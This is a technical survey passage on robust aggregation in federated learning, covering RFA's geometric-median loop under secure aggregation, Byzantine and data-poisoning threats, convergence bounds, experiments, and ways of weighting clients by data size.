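A server that can read the individual updates can avoid the threshold by starting from a robust point, such as their coordinate-wise median. The total distance at any starting point $z_0$ exceeds the minimum by at most $\|z_0-m\|$, and the smoothed iterations can increase this excess by at most $\nu/2$. The additive error is therefore at most $\|z_0-m\|+\nu/2$ after any number of steps. If $z_0$ is robust, a minority of clients cannot make this bound arbitrarily large.

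## Robust federated averaging and its communication cost

A server that holds all the updates can run as many iterations of Weiszfeld's method as it needs without contacting the clients again. But many federated systems hide individual updates from the server, because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that reconstruct raw training examples from exchanged gradients. These systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only a sum or a weighted average. The server then can't compute the distance from its current estimate to each update, which Weiszfeld's method requires. RFA computes an approximate geometric median under this restriction, but it needs extra communication.

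### Why masks allow sums but not medians

Secure aggregation hides numbers behind random masks that cancel when the server adds everything up. Suppose two clients hold the numbers 7 and 12 and calculate modulo 100, so 100 wraps round to 0. They agree on a random number that the server does not know, say 58. The first client adds it and sends 65. The second subtracts it, which gives −46, and sends 54 after wrapping. The server adds 65 and 54 to get 119, which wraps to 19, the correct sum. Each message on its own was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing about the client's number.

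With more clients, each client shares masks with several others and uses them to mask every coordinate of its update. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes the secret-sharing scheme usually added so that the server can finish the sum when some clients drop out.

To compute a weighted average, client $i$ sends its weighted update $\beta_i u_i$ and its weight $\beta_i$ under masks, $d+1$ numbers in all. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the weights. According to Pillutla and colleagues, masking adds on the order of $n\log n$ numbers to the $nd$ numbers in the updates of $n$ clients. For 100 clients and the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, that is several hundred numbers added to 166 million.

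Masks cancel only when updates are added, but computing a median requires comparisons or distances. Secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties jointly evaluate a function without revealing their inputs, can also handle medians. But Pillutla and colleagues note that its overhead for a general non-linear function is at least of the order of $nd\log n$. In the same example, that is about seven times the size of the updates, up to constants. A linear rule would avoid this overhead, but one corrupted client can choose the result of any linear rule. Pillutla and colleagues therefore argue that, with existing techniques, a system can have only two of robustness, privacy and low communication.

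### The loop between server and clients

RFA is a compromise between the three. Each client can compute the distance between the current estimate and its own update, which is the only non-linear step in Weiszfeld's method. One training round then runs as follows.

1. The server sends the model to $n$ randomly chosen clients. They train locally, as in FedAvg, and each keeps its update $u_i$.
2. The server broadcasts its current estimate $z_t$ of the geometric median.
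3. Client $i$ computes its own weight, $\beta_i=w_i/\max(\nu,\|z_t-u_i\|)$.
4. A secure average over all clients gives the next estimate, $z_{t+1}=\sum_i\beta_iu_i/\sum_i\beta_i$.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, the server adds the last estimate to the model.

Pillutla and colleagues use the term "iterative secure aggregate" for any rule that computes a sequence of weighted averages in which each client's weight depends only on the current estimate and that client's own update. Existing secure-averaging software can run such a rule unchanged, which they consider a major practical advantage over building a new robust protocol.

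Each iteration requires one secure average, so a training round takes three to five instead of FedAvg's one. An update to the digit-recognition network takes up about 6.7 MB when stored in four-byte numbers. A phone that uploads at 1 MB per second needs about 7 seconds for FedAvg and 20 seconds for three iterations of RFA. With RFA, the phone must also download each new estimate and stay connected until the loop ends. In Pillutla and colleagues' tests with little or no corruption, RFA needed about as many training rounds as FedAvg to reach the same accuracy, and therefore three times as many secure averages.

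The geometric median itself does not cause this extra communication, because a server that can see the updates can run the iterations without contacting the clients again. The usual claim that robust aggregation triples communication is therefore true only for systems that hide the updates from the server.

The loop also needs a wider range of integers than FedAvg does. Before masking, a client must convert its numbers to integers modulo some $M$. In FedAvg, the weights $w_i$ usually lie within a few orders of magnitude of each other. In RFA with $\nu=10^{-6}$, a client whose update coincides with the estimate multiplies its update by a million, while a client at distance 10 divides its update by ten. The integers must cover this factor of ten million, about 23 bits, in addition to the range of the updates. Pillutla and colleagues assume that $M$ is large enough and ignore rounding.

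Median of means can also combine the two goals. The server runs a separate secure average in each of the $k$ batches, sees only the batch averages, and computes their geometric median itself, so each client uploads only once. With 100 clients in batches of ten, every update is hidden among ten instead of a hundred, and the rule tolerates only four corrupted clients. But those four may break the protocol in any way within their batches, because a client can only spoil the average of its own batch. RFA tolerates far more corrupted clients, provided that they all take part in the loop honestly.

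### What the server can still learn

A weighted average hides an update only if its weight is well below 1. Pillutla and colleagues prove that, for equal $w_i$ and a start inside the convex hull of the updates, no client's share of the total weight exceeds

$$\frac{B}{B+(n-1)\bar\nu},$$

where $B$ is the largest distance between any two updates and $\bar\nu$ is the smallest denominator that occurs in the iteration. Suppose that 100 updates have length 1 and nearly perpendicular directions, so that they lie about 1.4 apart. If the estimate stays about 1 away from all of them, the bound is 1.4%, close to an equal share. If the estimate lands on one of the updates, $\bar\nu$ can be as small as $10^{-6}$ and the bound rises to 99.99%. The next average is then almost exactly that client's update. The bound also treats each average separately, although the server receives several averages of the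 same updates with different weights.

The protection assumes a server that follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn from the messages. A dishonest server could isolate a client's update by sending that client a different estimate. In the example above, suppose it sends zero to the target and a vector of length one million to the other 99 clients. The target computes a weight of 0.01, and the others compute about 0.00000001 each. The target's update then carries 99.99% of the weight in the secure average, although every client and the averaging protocol worked correctly. FedAvg's averaging step is not vulnerable to this attack because its weights do not depend on what the server broadcasts. To prevent this, clients would need a way to check that they all received the same estimate.

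### Clients that lie inside the loop

RFA's threat model excludes Byzantine clients because of the loop. A corrupted client may replace $u_i$ with any vector, but it must keep that vector throughout the loop and compute its weights by the formula.

A single client can defeat RFA by reporting a false weight. Suppose each of 100 clients has $w_i=0.01$ and the honest updates lie about 1 from the estimate, so that the 99 honest weights add up to about 0.99. If the attacker reports a weight of 10,000 and a vector $v$ multiplied by 10,000 in the last iteration, the new estimate differs from $v$ by less than 0.01% of the distance between $v$ and the honest average. Pillutla and colleagues state that no iterative secure aggregate can withstand Byzantine clients. The last step is a sum, so a client that can send any term can choose the sum, as in FedAvg.

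The server could catch this crude version. An honest client's vector $\beta_i(u_i-z_t)$ is never longer than $w_i$, so if every client is honest, a step can't be longer than $1/\sum_i\beta_i$, which the server can compute if it receives the sum of the weights. If that sum is 10,001, a step longer than 1/10,001 proves that somebody lied. The check is still weak, because an attacker can send a vector of length 1 instead of 0.01 with hardly any weight. If the honest vectors nearly cancel, the estimate moves by about 1, the typical distance of an honest update, and the step passes the check. An attacker who computed its weight honestly could move the estimate by only about 0.01.

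Whether it is reasonable to assume honest participation depends on the cause of the corruption. A phone with a broken camera, mislabelled photos or data poisoned by its owner still runs the aggregation code correctly. But someone who has replaced the training code to send an invented update can usually replace the aggregation code too. In the 2019 version of their paper, Pillutla and colleagues suggest using secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, to extend the guarantee to Byzantine clients.

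### The convergence theorem

The 2019 version proves convergence when all clients have the same data distribution. The 2022 journal version allows the distributions to differ. It covers least-squares regression, in which a model linear in its parameters predicts a number and training minimises the squared error. Every client's error function must be strongly convex, with curvature of at least $L$. Clients have equal weights, and each returns the average of the parameters from the second half of its local steps.

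The theorem concerns two corrupted shares. One is $\alpha$, the share among all the clients that the server can draw from, which must be below one half. The other is the share among the $n$ clients drawn in a particular round, which varies by chance. The server's operator chooses a cap $\alpha_{\max}$ between $\alpha$ and one half. If

$$n\ge\frac{\log(T/\delta)}{2(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha)^2},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share stays at or below the cap in all $T$ rounds. For $\alpha=0.25$, a cap of 0.4, 1,000 rounds and a failure probability of 0.01, the logarithm is 11.5 and the denominator 0.045, so the server needs 256 clients per round. This uses a general inequality. An exact binomial calculation for the same case gives about 170.

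When the share does stay below the cap, the expected squared error after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{2^T}+\frac{C}{(1-2\alpha_{\max})^2}\Big(\frac{d\,\sigma_y^2\,T}{L\,\tau\,2^T}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{n^2}+\Omega^2\Big).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the best shared model, $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $\tau$ is the number of local steps in the first round, and $C$ is a universal constant. The first term halves every round, which is linear convergence. The whole rate is "near-linear" because the next term has an extra factor of $T$.

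The cap involves a trade-off, since a higher one needs fewer clients but multiplies the remaining errors by a larger factor. For the same $\alpha$, number of rounds and failure probability:

| Cap $\alpha_{\max}$ | Clients per round | Factor $1/(1-2\alpha_{\max})^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2,303 | 6.25 |
| 0.35 | 576 | 11.1 |
| 0.40 | 256 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 144 | 100 |

The term with $\sigma_y^2$ shrinks only because the number of local steps in the theorem doubles every round. By the 21st round, each client would take about a million times as many steps as in the first. Over 1,000 rounds, the number of local steps has to stay constant, and the term becomes a fixed floor of $d\sigma_y^2/(L\tau)$.

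Even the first round needs many steps. The theorem requires

$$\tau\ge4\kappa\log\frac{128\,\kappa}{(1-2\alpha_{\max})^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{R^2}{L},$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of an input vector. This $\kappa$ is never smaller than $d$, because the average squared length of an input vector is the sum of the curvatures in $d$ directions. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, $d$ is 784, and with a cap of 0.4 each client must take at least 46,000 steps per round, each on a fresh sample. In the handwriting data that Pillutla and colleagues used, half of the clients had no more than about 160 training images.

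The solver's error enters the bound through $\epsilon$, the amount by which the total distance at the returned point may exceed the minimum. Pillutla and colleagues point out that this term vanishes as the number of clients grows, because it is divided by $n^2$. That holds if $\epsilon$ refers to a plain sum of $n$ distances. If the weights add up to one, as they do in RFA's algorithm, the additive-error bound for an inexact geometric median contains $\epsilon^2$ without the division, so adding clients does not shrink the term. The theorem also assumes that the solver reaches a given accuracy, which a fixed three iterations from the mean cannot do when an attacker's update is very far away.

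The last term, $\Omega^2$, measures heterogeneity, and more training does not reduce it. $\Omega$ is the largest distance between the best models of any two clients, multiplied by a factor of at least 1 that measures how much the spread of a client's inputs can exceed that of the pooled inputs. If the same model is best for every client, $\Omega$ is zero however much their inputs differ. Some error of this kind is unavoidable when there are corrupted clients, because the lower bound for any aggregate implies an error proportional to $\alpha^2$ times the squared distance between best models. The theorem's term lacks the factor $\alpha^2$, so it remains even when all clients are honest.

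### Tests on small models

Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on models that were small even then, and the results give little direct evidence about today's much larger networks. The tasks were recognising handwritten characters from EMNIST (62 classes, with 1,000 writers as clients), predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays (628 roles as clients), and judging the sentiment of tweets from the Sent140 data set (877 users as clients). The researchers tuned the learning rate for FedAvg without corruption and used the same rate for both methods, which if anything favours FedAvg.

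To corrupt data, they inverted the images into negatives, reversed the text or flipped the sentiment labels. At the highest level tested, the corrupted clients held a quarter of the total weight. A linear model on EMNIST reached the following accuracy:

| Method | No corruption | A quarter corrupted by negatives |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.3% | 41.2% |
| RFA | 62.9% | 52.8% |
| RFA with personalisation | 69.9% | 66.4% |

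RFA thus recovered about half of the accuracy that FedAvg lost, but was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than FedAvg when no clients were corrupted. This gap was smaller on the other tasks, under 0.4 points for Shakespeare and 0.3 for the tweets, and it disappeared when the clients' data were alike. Under heavy data corruption, RFA's accuracy also varied much less between runs than FedAvg's, which depended more on how many corrupted clients the server happened to draw.

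For deep networks trained on corrupted data, however, RFA and FedAvg were nearly equal with a convolutional network on EMNIST and within one standard deviation of each other with a recurrent network on Shakespeare. Pillutla and colleagues remark that how neural networks train on corrupted data is not well understood in general. Corrupted data produce updates of ordinary size, so a rule that weights updates by distance discounts them little. These results therefore do not support using RFA against poisoned data in a deep network.

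RFA had a large advantage when clients sent false updates. Under the omniscient attack, in which the corrupted clients know everyone's updates and reverse the sign of the weighted mean, FedAvg's accuracy on EMNIST fell to nearly 0% for both models. With a quarter of the weight corrupted, RFA reached over 40% with the linear model and 63.0% with the convolutional network. However, this attack targets the mean, and none of the tested attacks targeted RFA.

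On the tweets with flipped labels, RFA did better than the coordinate-wise median, clipping (shortening) long updates, and the trimmed mean, but worse than Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's criterion. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were both given the exact corrupted share. Multi-Krum also requires the server to see every update, so it does not work with plain secure aggregation. For a server that can see the updates, this comparison is an argument against choosing RFA by default.

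Personalisation brought the largest gain in the table. Each client keeps some personal parameters, which it adds to the shared ones when it makes predictions. In each round it first trains the personal parameters with the shared ones fixed, then the shared ones with the personal ones fixed. It submits only the shared part, and the server aggregates these parts with the geometric median. Corrupting a quarter of the weight then lowered accuracy by 3.5 points instead of 10.1. Personalisation also raised FedAvg's accuracy without corruption, to 70.1%, and on the tweets FedAvg and RFA performed almost identically when both used personalisation.

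### One secure average instead of three

To avoid the extra communication, Pillutla and colleagues also proposed a one-step variant, which weights each update by the inverse of its length and stops after one average. Each client sends only one more number per round than in FedAvg. With a quarter of the weight corrupted by negatives, one-step RFA reached 51.4% accuracy on the EMNIST linear model, against 52.8% for three iterations. Under the omniscient attack on the convolutional network, it did better than full RFA, 67.9% against 63.0%.

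A calculation makes this good performance less surprising. Suppose that all honest updates have the same length $\ell$ and that the corrupted clients send extremely long vectors in one direction. After the weighting, every client contributes a vector of length $w_i$ to the numerator, and the corrupted ones contribute almost nothing to the denominator. The result is the honest mean plus a shift of

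$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\ell .$$

At $\alpha=0.25$, the shift under one-step RFA is $0.33\ell$. The exact geometric median of many updates that consist mostly of independent noise shifts by $\alpha\ell/\sqrt{1-2\alpha}$, or $0.35\ell$, so the iterations that one-step RFA leaves out would not reduce the shift in this case.

The two rules differ when updates vary in length. The one-step rule sets each update's weight from its length alone, so it gives less weight to the long update of an honest client with a lot of unusual data, even if most clients' updates agree with it. More iterations would correct this, because the estimate moves towards the majority. The one-step rule is also vulnerable to nearly zero updates, as is any method that starts from zero.

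### Private robust aggregation in later work

Later researchers have looked for ways to make clients follow the protocol or to avoid relying on them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* lists statements that clients can prove, including that their update's length is below a limit and that they ran a training step correctly. It adds that practical systems keep the statements simple because clients must do extra computation to produce the proofs. For RFA, a client would have to prove that its weight follows from the formula and that it used the same update in every iteration, which means proving a distance over all $d$ coordinates three to five times per round.

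Several systems apply such checks to secure aggregation. *ByzSFL* (2025) aims for Byzantine robustness using zero-knowledge proofs, and notes that encryption complicates even a simple limit on the length of updates. *Armadillo* (2025) is a single-server secure-aggregation protocol that validates clients' inputs. Its ordinary clients keep no data between aggregations, and it protects their privacy against the server even if the attacker corrupts different clients after each training round. The paper also warns that two earlier systems with input validation, RoFL and ACORN-detect, claim privacy against a malicious server without a formal proof.

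Giskard, a protocol by Touat and colleagues, computes a different median, the coordinate-wise median, by counting, which suits cryptography. To find the median of numbers between −1 and 1, the participants first count how many of them hold a number of at most 0. If more than half do, the median lies in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. They repeat this with the midpoint of the remaining range until that range is narrow enough, which takes 11 counts for a precision of 0.001.

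Each participant answers every question with 0 or 1, and the protocol treats any other answer as 0, so a Byzantine participant can change a count by at most one. Small committees, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of participants, carry out the computation in a tree, without a central server. The protocol tolerates Byzantine participants up to a quarter of the total, compared with one half for the geometric median, but doesn't require them to behave honestly during the aggregation. In tests on networks of up to a million participants, Touat and colleagues reduced the communication of the busiest participant by almost three orders of magnitude compared with the closest competitor.

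For the digit-recognition network, 11 counts per coordinate require 18 million answers from each participant in every training round, before any cryptographic overhead. The protocol also protects individuals by adding random noise to each count. The variance of this noise is the number of counts divided by $2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the privacy budget and smaller values protect more. If a total budget of $\rho=1$ has to cover all 1,663,370 coordinates, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,000 participants. That is 0.3% of a million participants but 30% of ten thousand, so the method works best with very many participants.

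*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) also adapts the aggregation rule to the cryptography. It uses a pre-processing step from earlier work that helps robust rules work when clients' data differ, but omits the normalisation so that the step needs only the finite-field arithmetic of the secure computation.

Trusted hardware avoids the problem of computing on hidden numbers. A machine's owner can't read what its secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, holds, and clients can check which program the enclave runs before they send anything. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposes an enclave-based architecture for federated learning at Google, because cryptographic aggregation scales poorly and is open to Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients. According to *Securing Private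 Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), aggregation in an enclave also requires less work from each client than cryptographic aggregation. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) notes that with enclaves, clients don't have to upload at the same time.

An enclave would make RFA's repeated communication with clients unnecessary. The program inside it has access to every update, so it can start from a robust point and iterate until the geometric median is accurate, while each client uploads only once. Clients take no part in the aggregation, so a Byzantine client can do nothing worse than send a bad vector. However, clients must trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Enclaves also do not stop an attacker from registering many fake clients, and a median fails once these hold half of the weight.

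Even when the individual updates are hidden, the final result may still reveal something about a client. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise in proportion to the aggregate's sensitivity, the furthest it can move when one client's update changes. For updates of length at most $C$, the mean of $n$ clients moves by at most $2C/n$. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that Krum and the coordinate-wise median can move by $2C$, so they may need $n$ times as much noise.

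The geometric median can move just as far. If three of five clients send a vector $v$ of length $C$ and two send $-v$, the median is $v$. If one of the three then switches to $-v$, the median moves to $-v$, a distance of $2C$. Honest updates rarely split so evenly. *Private Geometric Median in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) shows that, with enough samples, a differentially private algorithm can approximate the geometric median to any chosen relative accuracy. In federated learning, this relative guarantee weakens as corrupted updates move farther away, so the server would also have to limit the length of the updates.

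## Weighting clients by the size of their data

FedAvg weights each client by its share of the data, $w_i=N_i/N$, and RFA keeps these weights when it replaces the mean with the geometric median. The weights match the training objective, since the model's average error over all $N$ samples is the sum of the clients' average errors, each multiplied by $N_i/N$. But with unequal weights, the breakdown point of one half refers to the share of weight rather than the number of clients, and a few clients may hold most of the weight.

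### When one client is the median

With weights, the balance condition makes client $j$'s update a geometric median if and only if

$$\Big\|\sum_{u_i\ne u_j}w_i\,\frac{u_i-u_j}{\|u_i-u_j\|}\Big\|\le w_j ,$$

provided that nobody else sent the same vector. The left side adds vectors of lengths $w_i$, so it can never exceed $1-w_j$. A client with half of the weight or more therefore meets the condition whatever the others send. If four clients hold 100, 100, 100 and 400 samples, the fourth has 57% of the weight, and its update is the median. Under FedAvg, the other three would still supply 43% of the average. Under the median, they have no effect at all, even when everybody is honest.

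A large client can take over with much less than half. Suppose that 100 clients hold the same amount of data, one more client holds $M$ times as much, and the updates are gradients that differ only through independent sampling noise. The large client's gradient is the most accurate, so it lies near the centre of the others, and their pulls on it nearly cancel. For many parameters, the combined pull in units of a small client's weight is

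$$\sqrt{\frac{100\,(100+M)}{1+M}} ,$$

which falls below $M$ at about $M=23$. The large client then has 19% of the weight and is the exact median. Its gradient has 2.3 times the error of the average over all 101 clients, because the median discards everything that the other 100 know.

Client sizes vary widely in the Shakespeare data that Pillutla and colleagues used. The 628 clients hold 2.2 million training examples. The median client has 1,170, the smallest 90 and the largest 70,600. If a round consists of the largest client and up to 60 clients of median size, the largest holds more than half the data, and its update alone determines the result.

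The published figures give only a range for how many clients make up half of the weight in the whole population. At least 16 clients are needed, even if all of them are as large as the largest. The 314 smaller clients hold at most 314 × 1,170 examples, or 17% of the data, so the largest 185 or so must hold at least half. The true number is therefore between 2.5% and 29% of the clients. An attacker who controlled all 314 smaller clients would have at most 17% of the weight, as long as the server knew the true sizes. The handwritten characters of EMNIST are spread more evenly across clients, and at least 244 of the 1,000 clients are needed to make up half of the weight.

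### False size reports

The server cannot see the data, so in most systems the clients report how much they have. *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) tested what happens when they lie. In one task, 100 clients held 60,000 images of digits, and a single attacker claimed 10 million samples, which gave it more than 99% of the weight. In each round, the attacker returned the server's model with its sign reversed. A weighted coordinate-wise median must then adopt the reversed model, because the attacker holds more than half of the weight. Accuracy under the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean fell below that of random guessing. The paper did not test the geometric median, but the balance condition gives it the same weakness.

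Attackers may also claim no more data than regular clients have. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) tested attackers who had 100 images each but claimed 2,500, the number each regular client had. The attackers trained as instructed, so their updates were poor but not malicious. With 8 attackers among 20 clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 20% under Multi-Krum and under FABA, a rule that discards updates far from the mean. Label flipping and sign flipping reduced accuracy by only 2% to 5%. Some of the 20% loss may come from missing data rather than false weights, since the attackers had 800 images in total and eight regular clients would have had 20,000.

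Shi and colleagues consider the modest lie more practical because a server can notice an extreme claim and demand proof. The geometric median offers some protection against the modest lie, though the experiment did not measure it. A gradient computed from 100 images is five times as noisy as one from 2,500, so it is usually about five times as far from the median and gets about a fifth of the influence.

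### Capping, ignoring or checking the sizes

Portnoy and colleagues propose a cap $U$ that replaces each client's reported size $N_i$ with $\min(N_i,U)$. The server's operator chooses how many corrupted clients $q$ to tolerate and the maximum share of the total weight they may hold. The server then picks the largest cap at which the $q$ heaviest clients hold no more than that share. For the four clients with 100, 100, 100 and 400 samples, one tolerated client and a limit of 40%, the cap is 200, because the largest client then has a weight of 200 out of a total of 500.

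The limit holds even if corrupted clients lie about their data sizes, since the server applies it to the $q$ clients with the largest reported sizes. Among all adjustments that satisfy the limit, capping changes the reported sizes least in total. If there are too many clients to ask, the server can set the cap from a random sample of them, with a safety margin.

Portnoy and colleagues note that the limit must be below one half for a median. In their experiments they set it to exactly 50%, which leaves no margin in the worst case. A limit of 49% is formally safe, but Minsker's constant rises steeply near one half.

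In tests with 10% of the clients attacking, capping the clients' data sizes, combined with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, gave almost the same accuracy as the attack-free run. Without attackers, capping was as accurate as weighting by full data size. Weighting all clients equally lowered accuracy, most of all with the coordinate-wise median, because the unweighted median of very unequal clients lies far from their weighted mean. Under attack, equal weights sometimes did slightly better than the cap, which lets corrupted clients claim up to the permitted share. With equal weights, clients gain nothing by misreporting their size, and accuracy drops little when clients hold similar amounts of data.

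Verifying the dataset sizes that clients report would keep the accuracy of full weighting, but Shi and colleagues point out that a server has neither the authority nor an effective way to inspect private data. Hospitals might agree to an audit, but millions of phone owners will not. A correct count also doesn't show that the data is good, because an attacker can store 70,600 worthless examples as easily as useful ones. Even when sizes are verified, a client with 57% of the weight still decides the result alone.

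### Square-root weights

Even if every client reports its data size accurately, $N_i/N$ may be the wrong weight for a median. A gradient averaged over $N_i$ samples typically lies $\sigma\sqrt{d/N_i}$ from the true gradient, where $\sigma$ is now the noise of one sample in one coordinate. Averaging such gradients with weights proportional to $N_i$, as FedAvg does, gives the least error.

The geometric median also divides each weight by the update's distance from the median. With size weights, that comes to

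$$\frac{N_i}{\sigma\sqrt{d/N_i}}\ \propto\ N_i^{3/2},$$

so a client with 100 times the data gets 1,000 times the influence. It counts twice for its size, once through its weight and once through its accuracy. Weights proportional to $\sqrt{N_i}$ remove the double counting and restore an influence proportional to $N_i$.

Suppose 90 clients have 100 samples each, ten have 10,000 each, and all draw from the same distribution. The table compares four ways to weight their geometric median. The cap limits the ten largest clients to 40% of the weight. The last column gives the error without attackers, relative to the best possible average.

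| Weights | Weight held by the ten large clients | Corrupted clients always tolerated, if sizes are true | Error relative to the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 92% | 5 | 1.04 |
| Square root of size | 53% | 9 | 1.00 |
| Size, capped at 600 | 40% | 24 | 1.01 |
| Equal | 10% | 49 | 1.81 |

The cap cuts the large clients' weight to 6% of its former value but adds hardly any error, because the median itself favours accurate updates. Equal weights tolerate about twice as many corrupted clients but lose much of the accuracy that the large clients provide.

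The table assumes that clients report their true sample counts. If ten of the small clients each claimed 10,000 samples, the cap would rise to 1,600 and they would hold 40% of the weight with less than 1% of the data. Without a cap, square-root weights don't protect against false counts, because a client can claim enough samples to outweigh all the others combined.

The square-root rule also assumes that updates differ mainly because of sampling noise. If they differ mainly because clients have different kinds of data, updates from large and small clients lie about equally far from the median, and weights proportional to data size give roughly the average used in the training objective. In FedAvg, clients make a fixed number of passes over their data, so a client with 60 times the data takes 60 times as many steps, and its update may be longer instead of more accurate.

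### Error bounds for unequal clients

Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, derive a similar weighting from theory. Their server minimises $\sum_i N_i\,\phi_i(\|z-u_i\|)$, where the Huber loss $\phi_i$ is quadratic up to a threshold $T_i$ and linear beyond it. Updates within the threshold count as in a mean, and more distant ones as in a geometric median. With one threshold for all clients, this is the function that RFA's smoothed Weiszfeld iteration minimises, with the floor $\nu$ in place of $T$. RFA keeps $\nu$ tiny, whereas Zhao and colleagues set $T$ to about the typical distance of an honest update, so that the server averages most honest updates.

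For clients of equal size with identically distributed data, they bound the gradient error, up to a constant, by

$$\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\sqrt{\frac nN}+\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big)\sqrt{d\log\frac N\delta} ,$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The part that depends on $\alpha$ has the same form as the shift of the plain geometric median under Gaussian noise.

For clients with unequal amounts of data, Zhao and colleagues set the distance threshold to $T_i=T_0+c/\sqrt{N_i}$, where $T_0$ and $c$ are constants. A large client's update should be accurate, so the server treats it as an outlier at a shorter distance. The error bound stays the same except that $1/(1-2\alpha)$ replaces $1/\sqrt{1-2\alpha}$. This raises the factor from 1.12 to 1.25 at $\alpha=0.1$, and from 2.2 to 5 at $\alpha=0.4$. They call it somewhat surprising that unequal amounts of data do not change the error rate.

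Uneven data sizes still matter, however, because $\alpha$ is now the larger of the corrupted clients' share of all clients and their share of all samples. If the client with 400 of the 700 samples is corrupted, $\alpha$ is 57% and there is no guarantee. Both shares matter because of the thresholds, which let a distant client pull with a force of at most $N_iT_i=T_0N_i+c\sqrt{N_i}$. Summed over the corrupted clients, the first term is proportional to their share of the samples, and the second also grows with their number. Bounding the share of samples requires true sizes, so the theorem does not cover false reports.

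In their experiments on unequal clients, Zhao and colleagues set $T_0$ to zero and used $T_i=2/\sqrt{N_i}$, which limits each client's pull to $2\sqrt{N_i}$ and so gives the square-root weights again. They spread the MNIST digits over 500 clients and had a fifth of them carry out an attack designed against their own rule. The rule's accuracy was nearly the same as with equal client sizes. Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median of means all lost some accuracy, although they were given the exact corrupted share.

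Under the Huber loss, a corrupted update beyond the threshold pulls on the result equally hard however far away it is, which biases the result. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that is constant beyond the threshold, so updates farther away have no pull.

RFA's theory covers unequal weights only in part. Its single-round guarantee holds for any weights and, like Minsker's lemma, allows any minority of the weight to count as corrupted. In the example with 90 small clients and ten large ones, the small clients have 8% of the weight, so they can all count as corrupted, and the bound then depends only on the ten accurate updates.

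The convergence theorem assumes equal weights. If clients have unequal weights and the server draws them uniformly, the inequality for the minimum number of clients per round raises that minimum by a factor equal to the square of the ratio between the largest and the average client size. For the Shakespeare data, this ratio is about 20. With a corrupted share of 25% and a cap of 40%, 256 clients per round sufficed under equal weights, but the inequality now requires about 100,000, and only 628 exist. The inequality is pessimistic, but a round can still go wrong if it includes one large corrupted client.

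A server can avoid this by drawing clients with probability proportional to the size of their data and then weighting each draw equally. The largest client in the Shakespeare dataset would make up 3.2% of the draws on average. The server would still need to cap reported sizes, since a client claiming 10 million examples would make up 82% of the draws.

Very unequal weights also slow ordinary training. In the 2021 workshop version of their paper, Portnoy and colleagues cite a convergence bound for FedAvg that grows with the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, and suggest that capping the weights may help even without attackers. For the Shakespeare data, the ratio is 784.

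### Learning the weights during training

If reported sizes are unreliable, the server can try to learn the clients' weights during training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) treats the weights as unknowns and minimises $\sum_iw_iF_i(\theta)$ over both $\theta$ and $w$, where $F_i$ is the error on client $i$'s data. The weights must add up to one, none may exceed a limit $t$, and at most $s$ of them may be non-zero. Without the limit $t$, the server could put all the weight on the client with the lowest error. With $s=n-q$ and $t=1/(n-q)$, the server drops exactly $q$ clients and weights the rest equally. A higher $t$ allows the remaining weights to differ.

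Their method, FedLAW, has two exchanges per round.

1. The clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The clients return their errors and gradients at the trial model.
3. The server raises the weights of clients whose first gradient agrees with the weighted gradient at the trial model, and lowers those of clients with high errors.
4. The server keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the limits, and updates the original model with them.

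FedLAW replaces data size with another self-reported number, the error, which a corrupted client can understate. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate theorem for falsely reported errors. Their main guarantee requires that corrupted gradients be no longer than the longest honest one, which the server can arrange approximately by shortening long updates. The bound is still loose, because for 100 clients with 10 corrupted, the noise term alone is at least nine times the typical distance of an honest gradient from its expected value. At the same corrupted share, the geometric median's constant is 1.01, with no limit on gradient length.

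FedLAW did better in experiments than the bound suggests. With 200 clients, 40% of them flipping labels, and data that differed moderately between clients, it reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. When the attackers reversed their gradients and the clients' data differed strongly, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the best alternative 56.2%, while versions of RFA diverged. The weights settled within about 20 rounds. None of the five attacks involved clients that behave well until the weights have settled, and the convergence proof assumes the weights change by ever smaller steps, so an attack that starts late is an obvious further test. FedLAW also requires the server to see every gradient, which rules out plain secure aggregation.

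*Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to networks without a central server. It multiplies each client's learning rate by a trustworthiness score between 0 and 1 that is estimated from the data.

### Batches of unequal clients

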